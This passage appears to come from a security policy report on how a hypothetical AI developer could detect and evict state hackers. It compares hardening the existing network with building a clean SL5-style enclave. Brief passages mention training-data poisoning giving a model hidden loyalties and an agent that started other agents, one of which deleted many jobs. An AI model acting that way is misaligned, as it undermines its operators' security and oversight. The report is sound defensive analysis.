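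Larkfield can measure how well its searchers detect intruders by hiring testers to plant harmless footholds and counting how many the searchers find. If the searchers find 14 out of 20, the best estimate of their detection rate is 70 percent, but with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be from about 46 to 88 percent. If a search then found nothing, the chance that an intruder was present would be between about 5 and 19 percent. This also assumes that the testers hide their footholds as well as a state would.

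A clean result also gets out of date. If a new intruder has a 1 percent chance of getting in each month and nobody looks again, an 11 percent chance that an intruder is present grows to about 21 percent within a year.

### What a compromise assessment examines

A compromise assessment is a search for signs of an existing break-in. Investigators look through records of sign-ins, network traffic and activity on individual machines, scan files for known malware, and copy computers' memory to see what was running. They also look for unusual behavior, even if the company allows it. Mandiant suggests ranking activity by how common it is and examining the rarest, such as a single administrator connecting to a backup server at night.

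Larkfield's investigators can search only the records that still exist. Mandiant notes that many companies keep logs for 90 days, while BRICKSTORM intruders stayed for more than a year on average. If an intruder checks its access every three weeks, 90 days of logs would contain about four visits, but probably not the original break-in. If it returns only every six months, there is about an even chance that the logs contain no visits.

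Firewalls are another gap, and some of the BRICKSTORM intruders hid in them. In September 2025, CISA's *Identify and Mitigate Potential Compromise of Cisco Devices* (2025) ordered federal agencies to find their Cisco firewalls, copy the memory of certain internet-facing ones and send the copies to CISA. Cisco had just released patches for two flaws that hackers were exploiting.

Seven months later, CISA announced that its monitoring had detected suspicious connections on one agency's Cisco device. The Record reported that investigators found a backdoor called FIRESTARTER, which had let the hackers return in March 2026 without using the original flaws again. The backdoor could survive restarts and updates, according to a CISA bulletin. Cisco said the mechanism had been unknown until then, so the September checks could not have looked for it specifically. An agency that installed the patches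 promptly could still have had hackers in its firewall if they had got in before it patched.

In its response, the government put little trust in clean results. FedRAMP, the program that approves cloud services for federal use, told providers to update their devices and unplug them from power even if they had found no sign of an intruder.

Stolen accounts leave a different gap in the evidence, because the sign-ins are recorded but look normal. Investigators may have no reason to single one out unless the administrator whose account was used remembers being on vacation at the time.

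### Implants below the operating system

Firmware is software stored on a computer's chips, including the code that runs before the operating system starts. Malware in firmware survives reinstalling the operating system and replacing the disk, the steps companies usually take to clean a machine.

The security company ESET described one such implant, LoJax, on its site WeLiveSecurity (2018). A Russian state group known as Sednit or APT28 targeted a few government organizations in the Balkans and in Central and Eastern Europe, and put the implant into at least one computer. Each time the computer started, the implant reinstalled the group's ordinary malware. Removing the implant required rewriting the chip by hand or replacing the motherboard.

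Dark Reading's *Rare 'CosmicStrand' UEFI Rootkit Swings into Cybercrime Orbit* credits the Chinese company Qihoo 360 with spotting a UEFI rootkit in 2017, although ESET believed that LoJax was the first anyone had found in a real attack. Kaspersky later found CosmicStrand, which it thinks is related to the 2017 rootkit. Attackers appear to have used CosmicStrand for several years.

Kaspersky also found MosaicRegressor in 2020. Its developers appeared to speak Chinese and targeted diplomats and nongovernmental organizations, according to Dark Reading's *Rare Firmware Rootkit Discovered Targeting Diplomats, NGOs*. In 2022, Kaspersky found MoonBounce, which it linked to APT41, a Chinese group known for state-sponsored spying, SecurityWeek reported.

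These five cases show that at least two countries' hackers can do this. They don't show how common it is, because few companies check their firmware. An AI developer has more to check than most, since the AI chips and network cards in its cluster have firmware of their own.

### Five months unnoticed in a federal agency

CISA (2024) describes the best public test of whether a large organization would notice a skilled intruder. In early 2023, a CISA team broke into a large federal civilian agency without warning the agency's security staff, a kind of exercise CISA calls SILENTSHIELD.

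The team got in through a web server that the agency had left unpatched for three months and, separately, by tricking an employee with an email. It found a file of passwords that a former employee had left on a shared drive. Two of the accounts it accessed had passwords that had not been changed in more than eight years. The team went on to take control of the agency's entire Windows network, then used the agency's connections to reach a second organization.

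After five months, the agency's security staff still hadn't reported the intrusion, so the team told them. By then, the team had begun imitating less careful hackers to get the staff's attention. A bug in one of the team's tools had also sent out 8 gigabytes of traffic in one afternoon, and the agency's monitoring had not treated this as unusual.

The agency's security software had caught several of the CISA team's tools, including the one in the original email, but staff didn't always read the alerts. Some system administrators spent weeks investigating strange network traffic without telling the security staff. The CISA team watched them investigate and moved its foothold.

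For the next three months, CISA helped the agency search but withheld details such as file names and addresses. The agency's staff found one of the team's tools and wrote rules to detect others like it. The rules found several close copies but missed all six other kinds of tool the team was using. Investigators also trusted file dates that the team had forged, so they misjudged when the intrusion began. They learned its full extent only after combining records from individual machines, the internal network, outgoing traffic and sign-ins.

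The exercise was easier for the agency than a real attack in two ways. CISA's team did not delete any logs, and CISA helped the agency judge whether it had found everything. After a real intrusion, nobody can check the investigators' findings against the intruder's own record of what they did.

This test covered one agency in 2023, and a leading AI developer may have better security staff. Larkfield could find out how it compares by asking for a similar test. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024) describes one that CISA ran at an infrastructure operator's request, and private companies also sell them.

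Data from real cases is a little more encouraging. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, victims found the first evidence themselves 52 percent of the time, up from 43 percent in 2024. Outsiders told them in 34 percent of cases and the attackers in 14 percent, usually to demand money. A state spy wouldn't announce itself, and if we exclude the cases where attackers did, about 40 percent of victims learned from an outsider. None of these figures include victims who still don't know they were breached.

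### What would raise confidence

Keeping logs for a long time, with copies an intruder can't erase, is probably the cheapest improvement if Larkfield starts early enough. Someone also has to read the logs. The agency in CISA's exercise had moved some important records to long-term storage without analyzing them.

Hardware attestation helps detect altered firmware. A protected chip measures the code that starts the computer, and another system checks the measurement against an approved version. Intel's related Boot Guard feature stops a computer from starting if someone has altered its firmware. ESET thought Boot Guard would have stopped LoJax if the victim's computer had supported it. The more familiar Secure Boot would not have helped, though ESET's white paper at first said it would. Neither attestation nor Boot Guard can detect a stolen password.

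Reproducible builds can similarly expose tampering during a build, and Wheeler's test covers the compiler itself.

Decoys, such as fake passwords or documents, can expose an intruder who uses real accounts. Employees have no reason to touch them, so almost any use is suspicious. Microsoft got a similar warning by accident when Storm-0558 kept trying its canceled key. If the password file that CISA's team found had been a decoy, the team's first attempt to use it could have revealed the intrusion. But an intruder who only checks occasionally that their access still works may never touch a decoy.

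Classified threat information is valuable because it doesn't depend on Larkfield's own records. A government that has broken into a hacking group's servers may find Larkfield's name there, even if the group left no trace at Larkfield. An outside warning can reveal an intruder, as the FBI's call to Littleton did. Silence from officials, like the absence of public reports, is much less informative. If officials would warn Larkfield of an intruder 20 percent of the time, hearing nothing would lower an 11 percent chance of intrusion only to about 9 percent. Larkfield would learn more by giving officials a list of its internet addresses to check, but it would need staff with security clearances to discuss the answer.

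### AI-assisted hunting and code audit

AI tools could help most with alerts that nobody reads. Mandiant reported in 2026 that security teams were already using AI to get more done. How well these tools work against a quiet intruder depends heavily on how often they raise false alarms. Suppose Larkfield records 5 million administrator actions a year, 20 of them the intruder's, and an AI reviewer catches 18 of the 20. If it wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the rest, staff have about 500 false alarms to investigate, or about ten a week, which is manageable. If it wrongly flags one in 100, they have about 50,000 and will probably start ignoring them.

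Such a reviewer can't recover deleted logs or inspect a firewall that produces no logs. An intruder who can read the reviewer's instructions could also learn what it ignores, as CISA's team did when it found the agency's detection rules on machines it had broken into.

AI tools also make an intruder's activity harder to detect. Mandiant investigated malware called QUIETVAULT that used an AI tool already on the victim's computer to search for passwords and tokens. At a company where AI assistants run thousands of commands a day, a few more may not stand out. Mandiant recommends learning what normal use of these tools looks like and watching for unusual prompts.

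Auditing code may be the more promising use of AI for a developer with thousands of outside packages, because no team of people could read them all. An AI auditor might have flagged the extra script in the XZ release file. It would be less likely to catch flaws that look like honest mistakes, and reading source code can't reveal a backdoor that exists only in the compiled program, as Thompson showed.

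Larkfield would naturally use its own model for this work, but it trained that model on the old network, where the intruder may have altered the training data. A model with hidden loyalties could overlook the intruder's code. Larkfield could have another company's model check the same code, for the same reason Wheeler uses a second compiler. To avoid sending its training methods to that company, it could choose a model it can download and run on its own machines.

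## Building a clean separate environment or hardening the existing network

Larkfield can't prove that its network is free of intruders, so it needs a plan that works even if one remains. It could harden the existing network, changing it part by part until an old foothold is of little use. Or it could build a separate environment that trusts nothing on the old network, and train its dangerous models there.

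### How hardening works

A company that hardens its network replaces the ways its systems trust each other while staff keep working. Larkfield would have four main jobs.

- It reissues trust by creating new signing keys, certificates and passwords on a system the intruder has never controlled.
- It segments the network, so that each laptop or server can reach only the services it needs.
- It makes services verify the user and the device on every request, instead of trusting any computer in the office.
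- It replaces old systems in stages, starting with those that control the most others.

The order matters, as it does in an eviction, because an intruder that still controls the sign-in system can steal the new credentials. Replacing servers in stages has a similar weakness. Suppose Larkfield replaces a tenth of its servers each month. If the new servers accept sign-ins from the old ones, the intruder can use a server due for replacement in the tenth month to get into the new servers installed in the first. To follow the clean source principle, the new servers should accept nothing that an old one could forge.

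### Google after Operation Aurora

The best-documented example is Google's. *A new approach to China* (2010) disclosed that in mid-December 2009 the company had detected an attack from China on its corporate network. The hackers had stolen intellectual property and targeted at least twenty other large companies. The campaign became known as Operation Aurora. Walker (2022), Google's president of global affairs, later described it as a case where the company "got it wrong".

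Google then redesigned how employees reach its internal systems and called the new design BeyondCorp. Most companies give extra privileges to any computer on the office network. Ward (2014), in *BeyondCorp*, pointed out that an attacker who gets past the firewall then has fairly easy access to everything behind it. Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, in *BeyondCorp*, describe how the new design instead treats internal and external networks as equally untrusted and grants access in tiers, according to the user and the state of the device. *A New Approach to Enterprise Security* explains that a continuously updated inventory tracks each device and that gateways check every request before it reaches a service.

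Security wasn't the only reason for the change. Google (2019) also cited the growing number of employees who worked away from the office.

Google's move to BeyondCorp, the best-known case of hardening an existing network, included building one layer from scratch. The company first considered blocking its old network from one server after another, but decided that this would be hard to coordinate and might stop people working. *Migrating to BeyondCorp* (Peck, Beyer and colleagues, 2017) describes how it instead built a new network in its final form and moved employees' devices onto it. Google also created a new certificate authority and put a certificate on every device.

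To avoid breaking anyone's work, Google installed software on employees' computers that recorded which connections the new network would have blocked. A computer with no such connections could move automatically. Once most web-based tools were behind the gateways, more than half of Google's devices moved within a year. The project eventually caused only 0.3 percent of the problems that Google's support staff handled. The team roughly estimated that easier remote access alone saved more than the project cost.

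But the preparation took much longer. Google needed years to make every office connection check a device's certificate, and several more before it could use its inventory to decide what each device could reach. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *9 Years After* (2019), security executive Andy Ellis said a similar change at his organization after Aurora took nine years.

### What BeyondCorp left behind

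Some work, including financial operations and physical security, didn't fit the new network, so Google let those employees stay on the old one temporarily. According to *BeyondCorp and the Long Tail of Zero Trust*, these exceptions lasted much longer than planned. After the main migration succeeded, managers lost interest, funding fell short, and Google turned off the system that found incompatible tools. During the pandemic, Google moved many of the remaining users to a VPN, which still trusted them for being on a particular network. It was still moving the last of them off the VPN after 2021, more than a decade after Aurora.

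Exceptions would help an intruder. Suppose Larkfield has 400 employees and lets 20 stay on the old network. An intruder with ten randomly chosen accounts has about a 40 percent chance of having at least one of those 20. At Google, full-time employees could grant themselves an exception if they used one of the tools on a list, so an intruder with any suitable account might have been able to do the same. Google's team concluded that exceptions should at least expire unless someone renews them.

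Peck and colleagues wrote that the migration aimed to reduce the threat of a successful attack while keeping people productive. They didn't claim to have removed intruders or shown that none remained. An intruder could have survived the migration, because Google moved a laptop by assigning it to a different network, which doesn't remove malware. An intruder working from an approved laptop under its owner's account would also pass the new checks.

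Such an intruder would have had much less to gain, however. It could reach only what the laptop's owner could reach, and the gateways would log each request. Google's survey of its network traffic also turned up unexpected and unauthorized connections. If Larkfield ran a similar survey, it might find its intruder by accident, though an intruder using the administrators' normal tools would be harder to spot.

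### The SL5 draft

The draft SL5 standard is probably the most detailed public design for a clean environment at an AI developer. It combines an air-gapped network with weight enclaves that run only tested and signed code and limit outgoing data in hardware. Thiergart and colleagues focused on measures that take years to prepare, so the draft leaves out many ordinary controls that a developer would also need.

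Its buildings follow the US government's rules for rooms that hold highly classified intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, ideally with no windows. People enter through pairs of interlocking doors that stop anyone slipping in behind them. Staff may not bring in wireless devices, and shielding stops radio signals from escaping. The racks holding the most sensitive machines have their own shielding, which weakens signals by a factor of ten billion.

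These rules apply to the whole air-gapped network, including researchers' desks. The draft also requires two authorized people to be present at all times, and lets only people with the highest of five levels of vetting enter unescorted. That level is meant for the few people who look after the weights. If Larkfield had 150 researchers with lower levels of vetting and one escort could watch five of them, it would need 30 escorts. It would have to vet far more people to the top level, or ask the standard's drafters to relax the rule.

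The vetting resembles a government security clearance. Employees fill in a long disclosure form, and at the top two levels the developer interviews them and their references. It repeats the screening every 13 to 18 months. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet people well enough to stop a leading state, and list this as an open question.

The AI chips, or accelerators, have to protect a model even if an intruder controls the computer they are plugged into. Data arrives encrypted, and the chip decrypts it only after locking the computer out of its memory. Each chip proves its identity and runs only signed code. Current chips don't fully meet these requirements. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, the memory protection depends partly on the computer's main processor. A thief could also combine several permitted operations to leak data that none of them would leak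 alone. Chipmakers have to build in the missing features before they finalize a design, so a developer needs to ask for them years in advance.

The accelerators and the limit on outgoing data are particularly useful against old footholds because both are meant to work even with an intruder inside the enclave. Vetting and signed code depend much more on a clean start. An intruder that controls the code-signing system can sign its own malware, making it look trustworthy.

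### RAND's design for running finished models

A second design covers only inference, the running of a model after training. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities that strictly separate their parts and connect some of them through data diodes, hardware that lets data travel in only one direction. RAND also wants formal verification, a mathematical proof that a component meets its specification, for the most important parts, including the rules for passing data between zones.

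Formal verification is stronger than testing, which covers only the cases someone tried. But a proof applies only to the verified component and the properties in its specification. An altered compiler or chip could still make the real system behave differently from the one in the proof.

One-way links also can't remove every route out. A model has to send back answers, so its facility needs some outgoing path, and a thief could try to hide pieces of the weights in those answers.

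RAND's facility would be easier to keep clean than a training enclave. Its software is fixed and it has few connections, so an intruder would have little to alter and few chances to get anything in. Larkfield's training code, by contrast, changes every day. RAND accepts that fixed software and limited connections make the design unsuitable for general use, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

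RAND says developers could build such a facility today with proven technology, although its next step is detailed design and prototyping. Other experts seem to think more development is needed. More than 20 specialists consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked formal verification and tamper-proof hardware for weights among the ten most important areas for further work. The facility would protect a model only from the day the model arrives, so it couldn't undo a theft during training or remove behavior that an intruder had planted through the training data.

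### What a clean start requires

A new environment has to come from somewhere, and its designers, machines, code and data may all have a connection to the old network.

| What goes in | How Larkfield could inherit the intruder | Proposed check | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans and orders | The intruder reads them on office computers | Design the enclave on new computers that never connect to the office | Invoices and conversations that reveal the project |
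| Staff | Someone the intruder recruited earlier moves to the new team | Vetting, and two people for every action involving weights | A recruit with a clean record |
| Chips and servers | A state tampers with equipment it knows Larkfield has ordered | Physical inspection, X-rays and electrical tests | Changes made during chip manufacture |
| Outside software | The intruder alters it on an office server | Rebuild it from source inside the enclave | A backdoor planted by the software's own maintainer |
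| Larkfield's own code | The intruder changed it years ago | Review it line by line, or rewrite it | Flaws that look like honest mistakes |
| Training data | The intruder added malicious files | Hold the data in a separate area for screening | Malicious text that the screening misses |

Larkfield could start with three engineers who buy ordinary laptops in shops chosen at random. They download an operating system, check its fingerprint against several independent sources, install it, and set up a new identity provider. They do all the design work on these new systems. The intruder may still notice that three senior engineers have gone quiet and that the finance department is paying an architect. Larkfield should assume the intruder knows a new facility is coming, and try to hide only the details that would help the intruder tamper with deliveries.

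A developer can replace its laptops much more easily than its experienced engineers and researchers. Harris and Harris want any national project to use a new data center with security built in from the start, but they describe insider threats as a big problem at the existing laboratories. The project would have to hire many of its staff from those laboratories, because few other people know how to train such models.

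The draft SL5 standard asks developers to test a sample of their accelerators before accepting delivery, to confirm that the security features work. Sampling is good at finding widespread faults but can easily miss a few altered chips. Suppose Larkfield buys 10,000 chips and tests 100. If a state has tampered with 100 of the 10,000, the sample has about a 63 percent chance of including at least one. If it has tampered with only five, the chance is about 5 percent. In either case, the test would still have to detect the change. Encrypting data between chips and requiring each one to run only signed code would limit what a few altered chips could do.

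A state could also tamper with the building's power and cooling equipment. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, recommends that the US Commerce Department map data center supply chains and discourage buying these components from China. That would make tampering harder for China, but it wouldn't help Larkfield check a cooling system it had already bought.

Larkfield can reduce the risk from its own code by bringing very little of it into the enclave. Suppose the company has 5 million lines of code and the enclave needs 200,000. A reviewer who carefully reads 200 lines an hour would need about six months of full-time work to read the enclave's code and more than 12 years to read all of the company's. The draft takes this approach to weight enclaves, allowing only the minimum necessary software.

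The draft requires developers to hold all training data from outside in a physically separate area until automated screening has checked it. People then review some or all of what the screening flags. Thiergart and colleagues admit that no current method reliably catches a skilled attacker, so they also ask developers to record which version of the detector checked each file, so that they can screen old data again if detectors improve. The draft doesn't make clear whether data from a developer's own office network counts as coming from outside, but it should count if the developer suspects an old foothold.

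### Comparing the two

| | Hardening the old network | Building a clean environment |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Mostly engineers' time and new tools | Secure buildings, special chips, vetting and escorts, plus the old network |
| Research speed | Some disruption during the change, little afterward | A lasting slowdown for everyone who works inside |
| Time to complete | Years for a company like Google, but with benefits along the way | Years, with little benefit until it is finished |
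| Protection against an intruder already present | Reduces what a foothold can reach, but may leave it in place | Shuts out office footholds, except through what Larkfield brings in |

Larkfield is much smaller than Google was, so it could harden its network faster. It could also build an ordinary separate network within months, but not the full SL5 design, which needs chips that may not exist yet.

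How much the enclave slows research depends mostly on how much work needs direct access to the weights. If a researcher can normally write and run an experiment in an hour, and the enclave's testing and signing adds another hour in which she can do nothing else useful, she would run half as many experiments. If only a quarter of Larkfield's experiments needed direct access to the weights, its total output would fall by about a fifth. For this reason, the draft lets other experiments run outside the weight enclaves, but still inside the air-gapped network, where researchers can't look things up online or quickly install a new package.

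This inconvenience is also a security risk, because people will ask for exceptions. Google had to make exceptions for printers even on its new network, which was much less strict than an air gap. Google's team also found that people and systems come to depend on whatever broad access they have. Nobody depends on broad access in a clean environment yet, so it is easier to be strict there from the first day than to take access away later.

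If an intruder is already present, a clean environment protects weights better than hardening does, because hardening leaves them on a network where the intruder may still have a foothold. Hardening is better for protecting algorithmic insights in the meantime, because the intruder is reading research now and an enclave that opens in three years can't prevent that. Hardening also makes the clean build safer, since the enclave's plans, code and data will sit on the old network until the move.

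### A small clean core

Larkfield could combine the two by building a small clean core for the weights, the training cluster and the code-signing system, and hardening everything around it. It could then vet perhaps 30 people thoroughly and review all the code in the core, while most researchers keep working in ordinary offices.

A core that holds only weights would leave most algorithmic insights outside it, which would fall short of the SL5 draft. The draft's air-gapped network also protects research and software that could help a rival build a similar model. Smaller experimental models, training data in preparation and the source code for the next run would also stay in the hardened offices. An intruder there couldn't copy the new model directly, but could still alter what goes into it.

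Researchers outside the core would also need to use the model, so an intruder with a researcher's account could use it too, and could copy some of its abilities through distillation. The limit on outgoing data wouldn't stop this, because answers are much smaller than weights. Suppose the intruder sent 100,000 prompts, about the scale of the Gemini campaign, and each answer was 1,000 tokens long. At about four bytes per token, all the answers would pass through a 1-megabit-per-second connection in less than an hour.

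Larkfield would need separate limits on how many questions each account can ask, and staff to notice unusual questions. To save bandwidth, the draft suggests removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave. That would also give someone training a copy less to work with, but make the model harder for honest researchers to study.

New code would enter the core every day, and results would leave it. Each crossing is a chance for the intruder, and a smaller core means more crossings because more of the work happens outside. If Larkfield also moved its code review and build system into the core, an intruder in the offices could propose a malicious change but couldn't approve it. The reviewers would then become the obvious people for a foreign intelligence service to approach, so Larkfield would have to vet them as carefully as the people who handle the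 weights.

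## What this means for developers that plan to strengthen security later

Even a small clean core would take money and research time from the day it opened, so Larkfield's managers will be tempted to wait until a model clearly needs it. Real developers face the same choice. The leading ones apparently can't yet stop a capable state, and their published plans mostly tie stronger security to what their models can do.

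### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

The Financial Times report of December 4, 2026, cited two unnamed people in putting OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said neither was "even fully at Rand SL-3", according to Gupta, in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*. She said better protection would mean isolating systems, controlling suppliers more tightly and limiting employees' access, which could slow research.

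Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. OpenAI replied that security was a core priority and that it had several layers of protection, according to Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*. Assessors without inside access can miss good defenses as easily as weaknesses, but Anthropic's own account of its limits is close to the rating.

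Anthropic aims its current protections, called ASL-3, at criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a security blog's review of the company's report. Anthropic puts sophisticated insiders and states that use chains of new zero-days out of scope, and says that no leading developer can stop them yet. RAND's SL3 covers much the same attackers as ASL-3, plus insiders such as disgruntled employees. Anthropic narrowed the scope of ASL-3 in May 2025. Before then, ASL-3 excluded only "highly sophisticated" insiders working for a state, but the change excluded all state-compromised insiders and sophisticated insiders generally (Anthropic, 2026).

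The exclusion describes an attacker's skill and methods, so it is unclear how Anthropic would classify a state intruder who got in years ago with a stolen password and has done little since.

The risk report lists ten controls on model weights. Some, such as limits on outgoing data and two-person approval for access to the weights, would work even against an intruder who got in before Anthropic added them. Hardware security keys and device checks mostly make entry harder, and an intruder working from an approved laptop might pass them. Anthropic withheld its caveats on six of the ten controls from the public version and didn't say which six, so outsiders can't judge how well each control works.

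Anthropic also expects states to become harder to stop, because it is adding computing power from cloud companies with uneven security and thinks AI is improving attackers' abilities faster than defenders'. It reasons that blocking other ways to copy a model, such as distillation, makes stealing the weights more attractive. A state that relies on distillation now could therefore have more use for an old foothold later.

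The leading developers may already need stronger security. In the same week as the Financial Times report, the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, though officials said the risk was not immediate and widespread, according to Daily Sabah. A state would want those discoveries now, whatever it expects of future models.

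### Plans that wait for a threshold

Most leading developers publish a safety framework that sets out which abilities would make a model dangerous and what precautions the company would then take. The version Anthropic adopted in October 2024 required ASL-3 security for models that reached certain capability thresholds. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a newsletter commentary by thezvi, the company now keeps ASL-3 for all its models and names RAND's SL4 in its recommendations for the whole industry.

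thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* quotes security goals that Anthropic plans to meet by the time a model crosses its threshold for automated research, which happens if AI doubles the rate of progress in AI capabilities. One is to complete "moonshot" research into unprecedented security against the best-resourced attackers, which Anthropic had started by April 2026. Another is to collect logs of all critical AI development in one place and have AI search them for security threats and suspicious insiders. That could expose an old foothold, but only if the logs go back far enough. Anthropic already centralizes some of its monitoring, but if it waited until the threshold to collect the rest, it would lose the records of the years before.

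In the essay that proposed an SL5 program, Nevo criticized the second versions of Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's frameworks. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that would substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. He wrote that OpenAI committed to no concrete security measures even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Either company may have strengthened its commitments since.

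*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that developers tended to promise to develop protections later instead of specifying them in advance. It scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. The scores measure what the documents commit to, and a company may do more than it promises.

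It is unclear whether any of the three frameworks accounts for an intruder who entered before the threshold. Anthropic's 2024 list of planned controls includes sweeping its buildings for intruders and planting fake model weights as bait, which could catch an intruder already in the network. But it does not include searching the network before the company relies on its new controls. Testing a model against such a threshold cannot reveal whether someone has a copy of the company's signing key.

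Stelling and colleagues recommend setting thresholds with a safety margin, so that protection is ready before a dangerous ability appears. A six-month margin might give Larkfield time to install new controls, but the intruder got in two years earlier.

Developers may also be late to recognize that a model has crossed a capability threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic said it was increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had crossed its research threshold, and that the judgment was more subjective than it would like. In explaining its rewritten policy, Anthropic called capability thresholds "far more ambiguous than anticipated", according to a summary on the unofficial site learn-anthropic.pages.dev.

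### Five years to build, six months to switch on

In 2024, RAND suggested that the strongest measures could take five years to put in place, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Weights*. Its examples were completely isolated networks and chips that decrypt weights without letting them leave the secure hardware. A developer that started in 2024 might therefore not finish until 2029.

The SL5 Task Force, which wrote the draft SL5 standard, wants developers, by 2028 or 2029, to be able to switch on that level of security within six months of deciding to. This is compatible with the five-year figure, which covers inventing and building the parts, while the six months is for putting them to use once they exist. Security leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, though Thiergart and colleagues note that contributing does not imply endorsement.

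Developers that plan to strengthen security later have little time to spare. The task force's main example of a company that would need SL5 is one close to fully automating AI research, and it notes that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028.

Suppose Larkfield prepares well by finding a site, ordering suitable chips and planning an enclave it can open in six months. Under its framework, it will begin work when tests show that the next model is likely to cross a threshold. It keeps its logs for one year.

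| Month | What Larkfield does | What an earlier foothold changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Trains modest models with ordinary office security | The intruder gets in through the recruiter's laptop |
| 3 | Nothing new | The intruder has copied training methods and a signing key |
| 12 | Starts deleting logs more than a year old | The record of the break-in disappears |
| 24 | Sees that the next model will probably cross the threshold, and starts its six-month plan | The intruder reads the plan and learns how long it has |
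| 24 to 30 | Replaces keys, hires monitoring staff and opens the enclave | The intruder sets up new footholds, or steals what it can before losing access |
| 30 | Starts training in the enclave | Code and data from the old network go in too |
| 33 | Finishes training, so the weights exist | The intruder needs a route into the enclave, or waits for the model's release |

If nobody is inside the network, the plan works. A foothold gained at month 0 may not last until month 24; the earlier calculation put the chance that it does at about 28 percent, assuming a half-life of 400 days. But if it does last, the six months would also have to cover finding and removing the intruder. Singapore's operation against hackers in its telephone networks took more than 11 months. To have a year for this before training starts, Larkfield would have to begin searching at month 18, six months before its framework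 requires any action.

A developer that prepared nothing has a worse problem. If Larkfield started a five-year program at month 24, it would finish at month 84, more than four years after the weights were created, even if no one had ever broken in. If it had prepared but recognized the threshold six months late, its enclave would open at month 36, three months too late unless it delayed the training run.

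### What Larkfield can't do late

Delay ruins some measures and hardly affects others.

| Measure | What is lost by starting two years late | Can Larkfield make up for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping logs, with copies an intruder can't reach | Evidence of who got in and what they took | No |
| Restricting who can read training methods | Every method the intruder has copied | No |
| Recording fingerprints of code and training data | A trustworthy version to compare with | No, because the intruder may already have changed the files |
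| Moving to encryption that should resist new methods of attack | The secrecy of any traffic an eavesdropper has recorded | Not for that traffic |
| Guarding signing keys in tamper-resistant devices | Whatever a thief has read with a stolen key | Partly, since new keys stop further use |
| Asking chipmakers for security features | Time | Only by waiting longer for the chips |
| New sign-in system, laptops and build tools for the enclave | Little | Yes |
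| Limits on data leaving the enclave | Little, if they are in place before the weights are | Yes |

The row on encryption follows from the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read once they can break the encryption. Eight large technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have urged organizations to switch to newer encryption methods as soon as possible. If Larkfield sends research between its offices over the internet today, a state could record it now and read it in 2030 without a foothold in Larkfield's network.

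An incident in Anthropic's August report shows why keeping records matters. An employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. That agent started others, one of which deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this.

In the other incident, a setting exempted contractors from the filters that block biological-weapons requests, and also stopped any record of what the filters would have flagged. This lasted nearly a year and covered about 133 million exchanges. Here, though, Anthropic still had transcripts, and when it checked them with a newer AI model, it found no evidence of concerning misuse. Neither incident involved a foreign intruder, but Larkfield could likewise search its old logs for the methods of a hacking group that nobody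 had heard of when the logs were saved.

Larkfield can build the enclave late because the enclave trusts nothing in the office, which protects it from an intruder there. An identity provider set up at month 29 is as good as one set up at month 5, and the intruder has had less time to study it. The enclave's staff, code and data are not new in the same way, so the fingerprints and logs have to come first.

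### Whether to spend on the old network

Early footholds can support opposite conclusions about spending. One is that Larkfield should harden its office network this year, because every month of weak security gives a state another chance to get in. The other is that Larkfield should save the money for a clean build, because an intruder may already be inside the old network and spending on it may buy little protection.

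The right choice depends partly on which security measures the money buys. Suppose that an intruder now in the network has a 50 percent chance of still being there in two years, and that a new intruder has a 30 percent chance of getting in and staying until then. Suppose also that measures that block entry, such as faster software updates, cut the new intruder's chance to 10 percent, while measures that find intruders, such as searching logs and firewalls, cut the existing intruder's chance to 25 percent. The table gives the chance that at least one intruder is present after two years.

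| Chance that an intruder is inside now | No new measures | Blocking only | Finding only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34% | 15% | 32% | 12% |
| 30% | 41% | 24% | 35% | 17% |
| 90% | 62% | 51% | 46% | 30% |

With these numbers, blocking new intruders is a better use of money than finding existing ones unless the chance that one is already inside exceeds about 73 percent. A developer that shares Harris and Harris's belief that China is almost certainly inside every leading laboratory should therefore spend more on finding intruders. The model understates the value of finding intruders, because good monitoring would also catch some new ones.

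Even with both, the last row shows a 30 percent chance that someone is inside. This is the best argument for a clean build, since the enclave doesn't depend on the old network being free of intruders. It also suggests not buying an expensive vault for weights on the old network, which would be useful for only a year or two if Larkfield plans to move them. A developer whose current models are dangerous would still need one.

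But Larkfield would still need to protect its research, and the code and data meant for the enclave, while they remain on the old network. Saving money is therefore a strong argument for delaying controls around future weights, but a weak one for delaying logs, internal limits on who can read research, and protection of the files that will move to the enclave.

Competition makes it harder for developers to strengthen security early. Nevo argues that a company that spends more on security than its rivals loses ground to them. A developer may therefore delay measures even when its security staff know they can't wait.

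### What governments could add

Rosen wants the US government to give developers classified threat assessments and specialized security staff. Threat information is much more useful to a developer that has kept its logs. Suppose an intelligence agency learns in month 30 that a hacking group used a particular internet address in month 2. If Larkfield has kept all its logs, it can check within an hour whether the address ever connected to its network. With only one year of logs, it can check back only to month 18, and might wrongly conclude that the group was never in its network.

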